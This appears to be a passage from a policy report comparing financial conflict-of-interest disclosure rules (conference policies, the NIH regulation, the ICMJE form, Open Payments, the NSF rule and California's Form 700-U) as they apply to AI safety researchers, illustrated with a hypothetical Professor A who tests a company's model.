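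In language processing, Gnewuch and colleagues found that companies had funded 11 per cent of papers from 2018 to 2022, while Bosten and Kleinberg found authors from industry on more than a quarter of papers from the same years. The samples overlap but are not identical, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how much the result depends on the measure. Gnewuch and colleagues argue that direct funding is the more precise sign of influence because it shapes what researchers study. That may be true of grants, but a researcher whose whole salary comes from a company surely depends on that company at least as much as one who receives a grant from it.

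Neither method would reliably detect Professor A's ties. The paper would count as company-funded only if the authors thanked X for the model access and the database recorded this as funding.

### Preprints, company reports and forum posts

Much research on AI safety first appears outside conferences, as preprints, reports on company websites or posts on online forums. Gnewuch and colleagues note that some important AI companies, including OpenAI and Mistral, publish mostly through their own channels. They suggest that the fall in company-funded conference papers after 2020 may partly reflect a wider move to such channels.

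Conference disclosure rules mostly don't apply to this work. ACM's policy always covers material that ACM has formally reviewed, and Cahill and colleagues cover works submitted to, published at or presented at ACL venues. A company that tests its own model and puts the report on its website is outside both. Readers of such a report at least know who paid for it. But an independent researcher who posts a safety test on a forum may have a grant from the company concerned, and no conference can require them to disclose it there.

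Disclosure rules only partly cover preprints of conference papers. FAccT allows preprints but keeps the competing-interests section for the final version. ACL Rolling Review will publish a submission as an anonymous preprint, which stays anonymous after the review ends, so readers cannot see where the authors work or who funds them.

Some work presented at a conference also never appears in full in its proceedings. FAccT offers a "non-archival" option, which suits people who plan to publish in a journal later. In 2026 the proceedings include only the title, authors and abstract of these papers, and authors choose whether to link to the full text. So even if a paper ends with a disclosure, readers could have trouble finding it.

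Conferences can influence what authors do before publication, though. Under an ACL policy by Cahill and colleagues, authors whose paper reveals a new way to make a model behave harmfully must try to contact the developer and wait at least 30 days before they first publish the weakness anywhere, including in a preprint. They must also record whom they contacted, when, and whether they received a reply. Authors who don't comply may be in breach of the policy when they submit the paper to an ACL venue. The ACL could similarly require authors to name their funders in any preprint of a paper they intend to submit.

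If Professor A's test uses a new attack on X's model, an ACL paper needs a record of the authors' messages to X but doesn't have to mention X's payments publicly. If Professor A publishes the test only on a forum, none of these conference rules applies, although the university can still ask about the payments.

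## The NIH regulation and the rules of medical journals

Disclosure is a condition of an NIH grant, so researchers cannot avoid it by submitting their paper elsewhere, as they can with a conference's rule. The regulation, Subpart F of Part 50 in Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to the university that receives the grant and, through it, to the researchers on the project. The researchers report their outside financial interests to the university, which decides which interests are conflicts and reports only those to the NIH.

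### From the 1995 rule to the 2011 revision

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, issued the first version of the regulation in 1995. Researchers had to report payments from a company if they expected more than $10,000 over the next 12 months, and shares if they were worth more than $10,000 or made up more than 5 per cent of the company. Researchers decided for themselves which of these interests were related to the funded research. The university then told the NIH that a conflict existed and that the university had dealt with it, but did not have to explain how.

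HHS gave its reasons for a stricter rule in *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011). Industry supplied 57 per cent of the money for biomedical research in 2003. The share of academic researchers with industry relationships had risen from 28 per cent in a 1996 survey to 53 per cent in a 2007 survey. HHS also cited press reports of alleged bias among researchers it funded, but did not name any of them.

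The best-known cases came from an investigation by Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who compared what researchers had told their universities with what drug companies said they had paid. In 2008 he reported that two Harvard psychiatrists had each earned at least $1.6 million from drug companies over about seven years and had for years left much of it off their disclosure forms. The Emory case, in which the NIH suspended a $9 million grant, came out of the same investigation. The payments in all these cases were far above the old $10,000 threshold, so the researchers already had a duty to report them. The universities had relied on the researchers' own accounts of what they earned.

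In 2009 the HHS inspector general found that nine in ten of the universities it examined relied entirely on researchers to judge which of their interests were related to their research. Congress then instructed HHS to strengthen the rule. HHS published the revision in August 2011 and gave universities a year to comply.

HHS halved the threshold to $5,000. Some commenters on the draft wanted to keep it at $10,000, while many others wanted to lower it to $100 or zero. HHS chose $5,000 to balance paperwork against benefit, and noted that a smaller sum could still create a conflict. It also began adding payments and shares together, and counting payments from the past 12 months instead of those forecast for the next year, because researchers are more likely to have records of past payments.

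### What researchers must report

*Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), the current regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a significant financial interest differently for public and private companies. For a publicly traded company, researchers add the payments they received in the past 12 months to the current value of their shares, and report the interest if the total exceeds $5,000. For a private company, they report payments above $5,000 and any shares or options, presumably because these have no market price and can become valuable quickly. They must also report income from patents and copyrights.

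Researchers must report travel that a company pays for or reimburses, including the trip's purpose, sponsor, destination and length. The regulation sets no minimum value for this travel. *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research*, a 2014 legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, gives the example of a chemical biologist who would probably have to disclose $100 in travel expenses from a drug company.

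The interests of a spouse or dependent child count as the researcher's own. Several things do not count:

- salary and royalties from the researcher's own university
- mutual funds and retirement accounts, if the researcher does not control the investments
- fees for lectures or advisory work from US government agencies, universities and teaching hospitals

Fees from other non-profit organisations do count, because some of these organisations get their money from companies with an interest in the results. Fees from foreign universities and governments also count, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest*, a section of the policy statement that sets the terms of NIH grants.

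Researchers must report an interest that reasonably appears related to their "institutional responsibilities", even if it is unrelated to the funded project. The university defines these responsibilities, which can include teaching and committee work as well as research. Many commenters wanted to limit them to research. HHS gave the example of a professor on a drug company's board who might not report the income under the narrower wording, believing that the company wants clinical expertise rather than research knowledge.

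Anyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the funded research must disclose their interests, whatever their title, so the rule can apply to a student. They must do so by the time the university applies for the grant, update the disclosure every year, and add any new interest within 30 days, including one acquired by marriage or inheritance.

### What the university does with the report

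A university official applies two tests to each interest. The first is whether the interest is related to the funded research, meaning that the research could affect the value of the interest or the finances of the company concerned. The official may ask the researcher to help decide this.

The second test is whether the interest could "directly and significantly" affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If so, it is a financial conflict of interest. HHS explained that "significantly" means a material effect on the research. It refused to extend the test to indirect effects or to give examples of interests that would count as conflicts, because circumstances vary so much. Two universities could therefore reach different decisions about identical ties, and HHS accepted that some variation was inevitable.

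If the official finds a conflict, the university must write a management plan before it spends any of the grant. It might appoint an independent monitor, change the research plan, take the researcher off part of the project, or require the researcher to disclose the conflict in publications. It can also make the researcher sell shares or end the relationship with the company. HHS did not intend universities to eliminate every conflict. It estimated that each plan would take 80 hours to develop and that monitoring compliance would take another 12 hours a year.

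The university also sends the NIH a report before spending the money. According to NIH, the report names the researcher and the company, describes the interest and explains why it conflicts with the research. It also sets out the main parts of the management plan and how the university will monitor it. The value of the interest can be given as a range, such as $5,000 to $9,999. The university updates the report each year, and has 60 days to report a conflict that it finds later. If it eliminates a conflict before spending any of the grant, it sends no report.

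Members of the public can also find out about a conflict, but only if it involves one of the project's senior or key personnel and the person still has the interest. The university must either publish the details on its website or send them within five business days to anyone who asks. The details include the researcher's name and role, the company, the type of interest and its approximate value, but not the management plan. HHS had originally proposed that every university publish this information online. Some commenters objected on privacy grounds, and others suggested releasing it on request, which HHS accepted as an alternative. Many also asked for a single federal website, but HHS thought universities were better able to put the information in context. Someone who wants to compare researchers at different universities may therefore have to ask each university separately.

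### Late disclosures and sanctions

If a university discovers a conflict late because a researcher did not report an interest or officials did not review it, the university has 60 days to review the interest and put at least an interim management plan in place. Within 120 days of establishing that someone broke the rules, it must complete a retrospective review of whether the conflict biased the research. The university must also do this review when a researcher ignores a management plan. If it finds bias, it sends the NIH a report on the harm and on whether the project is worth saving.

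Many commenters on the draft doubted that anyone could establish bias after the fact. This is a serious difficulty, because reviewers would have to reconstruct the same small decisions that make bias hard to see. HHS kept the review but dropped its proposal to require a mitigation plan even when the review found no bias. It expected about 50 reviews a year nationwide, with about five finding bias.

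The NIH can attach special conditions to a grant or suspend the funding. It can also ask to see a researcher's disclosures at any time, including those that the university considered harmless. If a researcher moves, the NIH can require the new university to enforce corrective action that the old one imposed. HHS rejected proposals for fines, dismissals and prison sentences, preferring to decide each case on its facts.

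A further penalty applies to clinical research that evaluates the safety or effectiveness of a drug, device or treatment. If the university failed to manage or report a conflict, it must make the researcher disclose the conflict in every public presentation of the results and request an addendum to earlier presentations.

The regulation has hardly changed since 2011. eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest*, which sets out the university's duties, now differs from the original text only in a reference to record-keeping rules. NIH (2026) revised its Grants Policy Statement in March 2026 but listed no significant changes to the section on financial conflicts. NIH's web page *Financial Conflict of Interest*, updated in June 2026, still describes the same tests and the 120-day review. The March revision did clarify a neighbouring rule on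 donations, which matters for Professor A's gift.

### Professor A with an NIH grant

Suppose the NIH had funded Professor A's safety test because it examines whether Company X's model gives dangerous medical advice. Professor A received $4,000 in consulting fees from X in the past 12 months and owns $3,000 of its shares. The fees and shares total $7,000, so Professor A must report them to the university.

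Neither amount alone exceeds the lower threshold of $5,000, so Professor A would not have to report either if HHS still counted payments and shares separately. If X were a private company, the fees would fall below the threshold, but Professor A would have to report the shares whatever their value.

The interest is clearly related to the research, because X could lose customers if the result is bad. The second test is harder to apply. One paper is unlikely to change the value of $3,000 in shares much, and an official might decide that $7,000 is too little to matter. But Professor A chooses the prompts, scores the borderline answers and may hope for more consulting work. A careful official would probably find a conflict and have someone with no ties to X do the scoring.

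The official could also ask Professor A to sell the shares before the university spends any of the grant. The total would then fall to $4,000, below the threshold. If the university decided that the sale eliminated the conflict, it would not send a report to the NIH and would have nothing to release to the public, even though Professor A had been a paid consultant for X within the past year.

The $100,000 gift does not count as a significant financial interest, because X gave it to the university and the definition covers payments to researchers and their families. If the university used some of the gift to pay Professor A's summer salary, that salary would not count either, because the regulation excludes salary from the researcher's own university. The $30,000 of free model access also doesn't count, since the university holds it and X did not provide it as payment for Professor A's services.

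However, under separate "other support" rules, grant applicants must also tell the NIH what other resources support their research. According to a table from NIH (2025), they must list donated goods or services worth $5,000 or more that they will use on the project. The model access therefore belongs among the facilities and resources listed in the application.

X's gift is less straightforward because the NIH exempts true gifts from disclosure, defining them as gifts where the giver expects nothing in return, including time, services or specific research. Researchers must disclose a donation that comes with an expectation, as the March 2026 revision clarified. *Reporting Monetary Donations on NIH Funding Applications*, a guide from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, adds that the amount makes no difference. X earmarked its gift for Professor A's group, but naming who benefits is probably not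 the same as expecting something back. Professor A would have to disclose the money if X asked for a particular study or a progress report. If X asked for nothing, neither set of rules would cover the gift, even though it is the largest of the five ties.

The student, who would have to disclose the internship at NeurIPS, has nothing to report here because it ended two years ago.

### Why the regulation misses most machine learning research

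The regulation covers only research funded by the NIH or another agency of the Public Health Service, the part of HHS that supports medical research. It also defines research as work "relating broadly to public health". It covers an NIH-funded study of an AI system that reads X-rays, but not a safety test funded by a company, a charity or the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF's own threshold was generally $10,000 when the Congressional Research Service compared the agencies in 2014.

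Most universities have conflict-of-interest policies that copy or extend the NIH regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a computer scientist without an NIH grant may well fill in a similar form. But in that case the regulation does not require the university to report a conflict to the NIH or release the details to the public.

The regulation mostly does not apply to scientists at AI companies either. A company that receives an NIH grant must follow the regulation, but its employees do not have to report their salaries or their shares in it. Small businesses are exempt in the first phase of a federal programme that funds early development, because HHS thought compliance would cost too much for firms that sometimes have only one to three employees.

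Medicine has a separate rule for company-funded studies. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug or device must disclose certain financial interests of the researchers who tested it, even if no federal money was involved. When the Congressional Research Service wrote its overview, these interests included payments above $25,000 from the company and, in general, shares worth more than $50,000. The thresholds are much higher than the NIH's, but the rule covers the case that matters most for AI safety, in which a company pays for tests of its own product. A general-purpose AI model does not need FDA approval, so Company X would not have to make such a disclosure.

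### The form that medical journals use

Medical journals have their own disclosure rules, which apply regardless of who funded the research. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors from leading journals. The ICMJE introduced a common form in 2009 so that authors would not have to answer different questions for each journal. NeurIPS probably took its wording from the Danish medical journal's form, which is an earlier version of the ICMJE form.

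Each author fills in a separate form. The first question is about all support for the manuscript, including funding, study materials and help with writing, with no time limit. The others mostly cover the past 36 months and ask about specific ties in turn:

- grants, contracts, royalties and patents
- consulting fees, lecture fees and payment for expert testimony
- travel support
- seats on boards and committees, including unpaid ones
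- shares and options
- gifts, equipment and other services
- any other financial or non-financial interest

The separate questions improve on the NeurIPS rule because authors have to report any shares or answer "none", without working out whether a share is a source of revenue. Authors can also use a comments column to say whether the money went to them or to their institution, but they are not asked for amounts.

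In 2020 the committee proposed asking authors about "relationships and activities" instead of conflicts of interest, so that they could list who paid them without admitting to a conflict. Readers can then decide which relationships matter.

The ICMJE also recommends that journals publish a statement of the funder's role in the study, much like the one FAccT required in 2023. It advises authors not to sign agreements that let a sponsor restrict their access to the data or their freedom to publish. A commenter on the 2010 draft asked HHS to restrict similar agreements, but the department replied that this was beyond the scope of its regulation.

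Authors disclose their ties when they submit a paper, so editors can take them into account before accepting it. The ICMJE treats deliberate failure to disclose as misconduct. But the disclosure form lists only what authors choose to report, and journals do not routinely check it.

If Professor A sent the safety test to a medical journal that uses the form, the journal would learn about all five ties. The model access counts as support for the manuscript, and other questions cover the fees, the shares and the gift. The student would list the internship on a separate form. The journal would not learn the amount of the $100,000 gift, but the NIH might not learn about the gift at all.

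### A register that companies fill in

Open Payments is a federal public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. Congress created it in 2010 through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of that year's health-care reform. Companies must report the payments, so the register does not depend on doctors' memory or honesty. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public health-insurance programmes, published the first data in September 2014 and updates the register every year.

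The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act covers companies whose products are paid for by Medicare, Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program. These companies report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals and, since 2021, to some other professionals such as nurse practitioners. Each entry names the recipient and the company and gives the date, amount and purpose of the payment, such as consulting, travel, research or a meal. The law originally set the minimum at $10 for a single payment, or $100 for a year's payments from one company, and both figures rise with inflation. Doctors have 45 days to check the entries and dispute mistakes before publication. A company that fails to report a payment can be fined.

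Anyone can search the register for free, and auditors have used it to check the disclosure statements in medical papers. But it leaves out researchers who are not doctors or other listed professionals, even if they work on drug trials. Companies do not have to report shares that a doctor has bought in a large publicly traded company. They can also delay publication of some research payments for up to four years to protect products still in development.

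None of Professor A's ties would be in the register, because X makes AI models and Professor A is not a doctor. The table also shows what would happen if Professor A were a doctor and X a drug company.

| Tie to Company X | NIH conflict-of-interest regulation | NIH "other support" rules | ICMJE form | Open Payments, if A were a doctor and X a drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees, $4,000 | Yes, added to the shares | Depends on the work | Yes | Yes, with the amount |
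| Shares, $3,000 | Yes, added to the fees | No | Yes | No, if A bought them on the stock market |
| Gift to A's group, $100,000 | No | Only if X expects something in return | Yes | If a teaching hospital received it |
| Free model access, $30,000 | No | Yes | Yes | If a teaching hospital received it |
| Student's internship two years ago | No | No | Yes | No, unless the student was a doctor |

The NIH requires researchers to disclose paid consulting as other support if, for example, it involves doing research for the company.

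### Criticisms of the NIH system

Universities have complained about the cost. After several commenters on the 2010 draft objected that its estimates were too low, HHS raised some of them and estimated that the whole system would cost about $23.2 million a year. The 1995 rule already accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the burden, so the revision itself would add less than $5 million. HHS also pointed out that universities could claim the expense as overhead on their grants, but conceded that existing limits might prevent them from recovering all of it.

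The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, collected data from 74 institutions for its *Metrics Project*. The data covered the year before the new rule took effect and the two years after. In *Implementing the Regulations on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2015), the AAMC reported a substantial impact on costs and staff. According to the trade magazine MM&M, the institutions spent $23 million implementing the rule between 2011 and 2012.

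The two totals are similar only by coincidence. HHS estimated the annual cost for about 2,000 funded institutions, or less than $12,000 each. If all 74 surveyed institutions contributed to the AAMC's total, they spent an average of about $310,000. Some of this was probably the one-off cost of setting up new systems, and medical schools have far more researchers to review than a typical grant recipient. The AAMC also represents the institutions that have to pay. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that HHS underestimated the cost to big medical schools.

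The benefits of this spending are less clear. MM&M reported that the lower threshold increased the number of disclosures at 79 per cent of the institutions, but that fewer than 45 per cent of the reported disclosures were conflicts. HHS had expected a much smaller share, with 950 conflict reports a year from 38,000 researchers who had something to disclose. Officials have to see an interest to know that it is harmless, although critics can argue that harmless interests take up most of their time. The earlier system, in which researchers decided for themselves which interests were harmless, had failed badly.

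Some critics also questioned whether the rule was necessary, because little research showed that conflicts had damaged HHS-funded work. HHS acknowledged that the evidence was limited, but replied that the rule was meant to prevent bias rather than respond to proven cases, and that the public needed confidence in the results.

A more serious weakness is that the system still relies on self-reporting. Since the 2011 revision, researchers no longer decide which interests are related to a project, but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, they still make the first decision about what to disclose. They now have to report a wider range of interests, update them every year and take training at least every four years, which should reduce honest mistakes. These requirements do much less to stop someone from hiding income on purpose, because the regulation does not require universities to compare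 disclosures with any outside record.

Open Payments makes such a comparison possible for doctors. While HHS was considering the draft, the advocacy group Community Catalyst warned that universities could be caught out by payments they first learned about from the new register. Its *AAMC, others seek to weaken NIH proposed rule on research conflicts* criticised the AAMC for proposing to let universities sometimes waive an investigation into undisclosed interests. HHS kept the mandatory review of conflicts that a researcher had failed to disclose. There is no equivalent register for computer scientists, so a university would find it much harder to discover that one of them had left out a consulting contract with an AI company.

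Critics also object that universities judge their own staff. A university may be reluctant to impose strict conditions on a researcher who brings in large grants. Some commenters wanted the NIH or another outside body to make the decisions. HHS answered that universities know the circumstances best and that the NIH would oversee them, using the more detailed conflict reports, site visits and its power to request any disclosure. This answer is reasonable when the university has found a conflict, but if the university wrongly decides that there is none, the NIH receives no report and has no particular reason to request the researcher's disclosures.

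HHS also left universities to make sure that the officials who review disclosures have no conflicts of their own, and it put off the question of conflicts held by the university itself. It had asked whether universities should at least have a policy on these, but concluded that requiring one would cause confusion without more guidance on what it should contain. In Professor A's case, the official who decides whether $7,000 from Company X is a conflict works for a university that has just accepted $100,000 from the same company. The regulation does not require the university to report that gift to the NIH as a conflict.

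## University reporting under the National Science Foundation rule and California's public form

American computer scientists are more likely to have a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) than from the NIH, and the NSF rule on financial conflicts is less demanding. Universities collect the disclosures but rarely have to report anything to the NSF. California also requires professors at its public universities who accept a company's money for research to declare any personal ties to that company on a form that anyone can read.

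### What researchers must report to the university

The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes about 8,300 awards a year and funds about 3,000 organisations, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Its conflict-of-interest rule is in *Chapter IX* of its guide for applicants and grant recipients. The rule applies to recipients with more than 50 employees, so it covers any normal university but not a small non-profit that tests AI models. A covered organisation must have a written policy, enforce it, and deal with any conflict before it spends the award.

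Much the same people must report as under the NIH regulation, and they can include students. They report an interest if the research would reasonably appear to affect it or the finances of the company concerned. The interests of a spouse or dependent child count too.

Under the NSF rule, payments count only if they exceed $10,000 over 12 months. Researchers can leave out shares only if they are worth no more than $10,000 and make up no more than 5 per cent of the company. A $3,000 stake in a start-up worth $50,000 would count, because it is 6 per cent of the company. For a large public company, only the dollar value matters in practice. NSF does not add payments and shares together as the NIH does, so a researcher with $9,000 in fees and $9,000 in shares from the same public company does not have to report either.

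The text on payments is oddly worded because it applies a forecast to a past period, exempting payments "not expected to exceed $10,000 during the prior twelve-month period". The University of California (UC) asks about both the past 12 months and the next 12, according to *Disclosure Requirements in Research*, a presentation by a university lawyer and a research administrator (Auriti and Morgan, 2019).

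NSF also exempts fees for lectures and advisory work if a public or non-profit body pays them, while NIH counts such fees from most non-profits. Under the NSF rule, a researcher would not have to report $20,000 in lecture fees from a non-profit, even if an AI company funds that non-profit.

The NSF rule resembles the NIH's original 1995 regulation because the two agencies coordinated their work. The NSF published its policy in June 1994 and required new certifications in proposals starting in October 1995. Unlike the NIH, the NSF still has the $10,000 threshold and leaves researchers to decide which interests are related to their research.

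### When NSF itself finds out

Researchers must disclose their interests to the university by the time it submits the proposal, and update the disclosure every year or whenever a new interest arises. A university reviewer applies the same test for a conflict as under the NIH regulation and can impose similar conditions.

Universities report to the NIH every conflict they have not eliminated. A university must inform the National Science Foundation's (NSF) lawyers only if it cannot manage a conflict satisfactorily, or if it lets the research go ahead without conditions despite a conflict. It may waive conditions if they would be ineffective or unfair and the benefits to science, technology transfer or public welfare outweigh the possible harm. A university that writes an adequate management plan doesn't have to report the conflict to NSF.

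When a university reports a conflict it can't manage, the National Science Foundation's lawyers read the university's policy, ask what it intends to do, and ask it to confirm once it has acted. They check whether the university is following its own policy, not whether the conflict biased the research.

The NSF rule gives the public no right to see a disclosure or learn about a conflict. A university can require a researcher to announce an interest publicly as one of its conditions, but it doesn't have to. Universities have a good deal less paperwork under this rule than under the NIH system. But NSF never sees the ordinary cases, so it cannot tell whether some universities are much more lenient than others.

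### The draft guidance of 2026

NSF is replacing the guide that contains this rule. In June 2026 it published a draft under a new name, the Guidance on Financial Assistance. NSF wanted to make its policies easier to find and understand, according to its *Revisions to the NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026). But the draft also adopted changes that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed for all federal grants but not yet finalized. Van Deelen (2026) explains in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that OMB wanted political appointees to approve grants and wanted agencies to be able to end them when priorities changed.

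NSF received more than 3,000 comments. The University of California (2026) urged NSF not to issue the draft as written, partly because universities might have to change their systems twice if OMB revised its proposal. In October NSF published a second version. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies, welcomed NSF's decisions to remove the text based on OMB's proposal and to wait for the final government-wide rules.

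The new guidance was still a draft when the second comment period closed on 27 November 2026. In its July presentation, NSF said it aimed to issue the guidance in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The existing rule applies until NSF issues the new guidance.

The revision will probably have little effect on financial disclosure. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists some of the main changes in the June draft, and the list does not include changes to the $10,000 thresholds or to the circumstances in which universities must inform NSF. The June draft did add a disclosure about former NSF staff, going back two years. The University of California treated this addition as one of the provisions that depended on OMB, so NSF may have dropped it in October.

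The National Science Foundation's previous round of changes, in December 2025, also left the conflict-of-interest rule unchanged. *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) made 16 revisions, including several on foreign money and research security.

### Reporting foreign ties

Research-security rules, which cover foreign ties, have grown much faster than rules on financial conflicts. People sometimes confuse the two because both require researchers to disclose outside relationships. Research-security rules are meant to protect American research from foreign governments, and they do little to show whether a company paid someone who was testing its product.

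Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, universities that receive NSF money directly must report to NSF each year any financial support of $50,000 or more, including gifts and contracts, from sources associated with a "country of concern", such as China. Professor A's university would have to report Company X's $100,000 gift if X were Chinese but not if X were American, although the gift could bias the safety test just as much in either case.

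NSF also plans to prohibit researchers from using its grants to work with certain restricted organisations or their employees. Researchers and universities would have to certify that they comply. The University of California objected that the government's lists generally name organisations, not their employees, so a university could miss an affiliation a collaborator had not disclosed. The October version ties the prohibition to specific government lists, according to FASEB, which had asked for this.

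NSF applicants must list the other support for their research, both foreign and domestic, including in-kind support such as free equipment. The requirement was originally meant to prevent two sponsors from paying for the same work and researchers from promising more time than they had, but NSF now treats omissions as a research-security matter. If a university discovers that a lead investigator left out an in-kind contribution, it must inform NSF within 30 days. It does not have to tell NSF about a financial conflict that it can manage.

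### Annual reports on outside work

Universities also ask about outside work unrelated to a particular grant. The University of California, whose ten campuses include Berkeley and Los Angeles, requires an annual report from most faculty, including those with nothing to declare. Auriti and Morgan described the system in 2019.

Faculty need advance approval for large commitments, such as taking a job at a company, founding one or becoming an executive, and for involving students in any outside professional work. They don't normally need approval to consult, sit on a company's board or give workshops for industry, but they include these activities in their annual report. They describe the work and the organisation and estimate how many days it took, because the university limits how much time faculty can spend on such activities.

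The report is meant to detect a "conflict of commitment", outside work that interferes with a professor's duties to the university, so it is of limited use for detecting bias. Medical faculty on a special pay plan must report how much they earned, but other faculty, including most computer scientists, report only their time. Two days of consulting therefore look the same in their reports whether the company paid $1,000 or $100,000. The report also leaves out shares, which take up no working time, and gifts and free computing for the university, which aren't outside work.

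The reports usually go to the department head. In 2019, nine of the ten campuses used a shared online system for them. Auriti and Morgan do not mention any way for the public to see the reports, but they describe a separate state form on financial interests that is a public record.

### Who files California's Form 700-U

The form comes from California's Political Reform Act of 1974, which requires public officials to disclose personal interests that their decisions might affect. At a public university, accepting private money for a research project counts as such a decision. This rule predates the federal ones. Naples (1985) told the presidents of the California State University in *Amendment to CSU Conflict of Interest Code* that its trustees had adopted the requirement in January 1985.

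Form 700-U applies to anyone at the University of California or the California State University who has principal responsibility for a research project with private funding. Students file it only if they run the project. Professors at Stanford don't file it because Stanford is a private university.

California Regulations' *Statements of Economic Interests* requires the form for any contract or grant from a non-governmental body, and for any other money that such a body earmarks for a specific project or researcher. There is no minimum amount. The researcher has to file before the university gives final acceptance of the money, and again within 30 days if the funder renews it. A researcher with no ties to the funder still has to file a form saying so.

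Campuses apply the state rule slightly differently. UC Santa Barbara's *California Law* tells researchers to file when they submit a proposal, earlier than the state requires. UC San Francisco's *Disclosures for Privately Funded Research* extends the requirement to earmarked gifts from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. If the form reveals a tie, the campus cannot accept the money until a committee has reviewed the tie.

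The regulation exempts more than a hundred named private funders, mostly medical charities, scholarly societies and old foundations, such as the American Cancer Society and the Ford Foundation. Other non-profits can qualify if they are long established, have a national reputation, work across a broad area, and have no major company funding or company ties. The University of California's *List of "Exempt Organizations"* also exempts non-profit educational institutions.

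No charity that specialises in AI safety is on the university's list, so a grant from one would require the form. Most are probably too new to qualify for the list, and a foundation set up by an AI company should fail the test on corporate ties.

### What the form asks and who can read it

The current version, for 2025 and 2026, comes from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that enforces the Political Reform Act. The researcher names the funder, states how much it is giving for the research, and answers questions about personal ties to it:

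- any position with the funder, including as a consultant
- investments worth $2,000 or more
- income of $500 or more
- loans of $500 or more
- personal gifts worth $50 or more
- payments for travel

For a new grant or gift, the researcher reports income and gifts received in the 12 months before the award, and investments held on the date of the award. The researcher ticks a range for income and investments, such as $1,001 to $10,000, but gives the actual value of a gift. A spouse's income and investments count as well.

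Researchers sign California's form under penalty of perjury, and those who leave out an interest or fail to file can face fines and university discipline. These penalties are a stronger deterrent than anything at NeurIPS, but the form still relies on researchers to report their own interests.

Each form is a public record that anyone can inspect and copy. UC Legal, the university's legal office, says the university must give Form 700 statements, the wider family that includes this form, to anyone who asks. The researcher files the form with the university, so a reader has to know that it exists and ask the right campus for it. A paper's readers would have no particular reason to ask, since the form is not attached to the paper.

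If the form shows a tie to the funder, the campus must review it. The University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest*, a draft of the policy it issued in October 2018, requires a committee to conduct the review if the researcher has received $10,000 or more from the funder in the past 12 months, owns at least $10,000 of its shares, or has a position with it, even as a consultant on a small fee. The committee can recommend that the university refuse the money or accept it with conditions. Auriti and Morgan list testing the funder's own products among the circumstances that call for special consideration.

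The form is seriously limited because it asks only about the body funding the research. If a rival of Company X paid for a safety test of X's model, the researcher would have to declare ties to the rival but not to X. Government grants don't trigger the form. A professor could therefore earn $9,000 a year from X, test X's model with an NSF grant, and have nothing to declare under either system.

### Gifts and free computing

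The federal rules on financial interests mostly do not cover gifts that a company makes to a university for a particular professor's work, but California requires its form when a gift is earmarked in this way. The University of California explicitly includes gifts to a laboratory or research programme that the professor leads. A gift to a whole department, with no project or researcher named, would not count.

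Free computing is harder to classify. The state regulation refers to contracts, grants and "other funds", but access to an AI model is not money. The university's policy adds in-kind support under a material transfer agreement, a contract that normally covers physical research materials such as cell samples. UC Merced says that receiving data under a data use agreement can sometimes require the form too. None of these rules mentions computing time or model access.

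Whether the researcher must file may therefore depend on how X provides access. If X provides it under a research contract with the university, the contract could trigger the form. If X adds free credit to the laboratory's account, the researcher might not have to file, even if the credit is worth more than a typical small grant. The FPPC could fix this by adding computing and model access to the triggers.

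### Professor A under both rules

Professor A could run the safety test on an NSF grant without reporting any financial interest in X. The $4,000 in consulting fees and $3,000 in shares are each below $10,000, and the shares are a tiny fraction of a publicly traded company. Their total of $7,000 was enough to require a report under the NIH regulation, but it does not require one under the NSF rule. The student's internship ended too long ago to count.

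The free model access might still appear in the grant application as in-kind support, and so might the gift if it paid for some of Professor A's research. But neither entry would reveal the fees or shares as a conflict.

At a University of California campus, Professor A would have to file Form 700-U because of X's $100,000 gift. The form would disclose the size of the gift, which readers would not learn from the NeurIPS statement or the ICMJE form. If X made the gift after paying the consulting fees, the form would also disclose the fees and the shares.

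| Tie to Company X | NSF financial rule | University of California annual report | Form 700-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees, $4,000 | No | Yes, without the amount | Yes, as $1,001 to $10,000 |
| Shares, $3,000 | No | No | Yes, as $2,000 to $10,000 |
| Gift to A's group, $100,000 | No | No | Yes, with the amount |
| Free model access, $30,000 | No | No | Unclear |
| Student's internship two years ago | No | No | No |
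| Who can see the disclosure | The university | Usually the head of department | Anyone who asks |

A committee would have to review the case because Professor A consults for X, but it would be reviewing the research that the gift supports. If the gift paid for other work in the group, the committee might never consider the safety test.

What the form shows also depends on timing. If X made the gift in January and first hired Professor A in March, the form would show no consulting fees, and Professor A would not have to file another unless X renewed the funding. Professor A could also keep the shares off the form by selling them before the award. If X had never made the gift, Professor A would probably not have to file the form, so the fees and shares would stay private even though both are above California's thresholds.

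## Three disputes over undisclosed ties in AI evaluation and policy

Ties that the rules don't require people to disclose sometimes become public. Since 2024 a contractor, a group of critics and a journalist have each drawn attention to links between AI companies and people who test AI models or advise governments on them. No conference rule applied to any of the disputed work when it first appeared.

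### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It is a set of difficult mathematics problems for comparing AI models, and more than 60 mathematicians helped to write it. Epoch kept the problems secret because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to solve the problems. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf.

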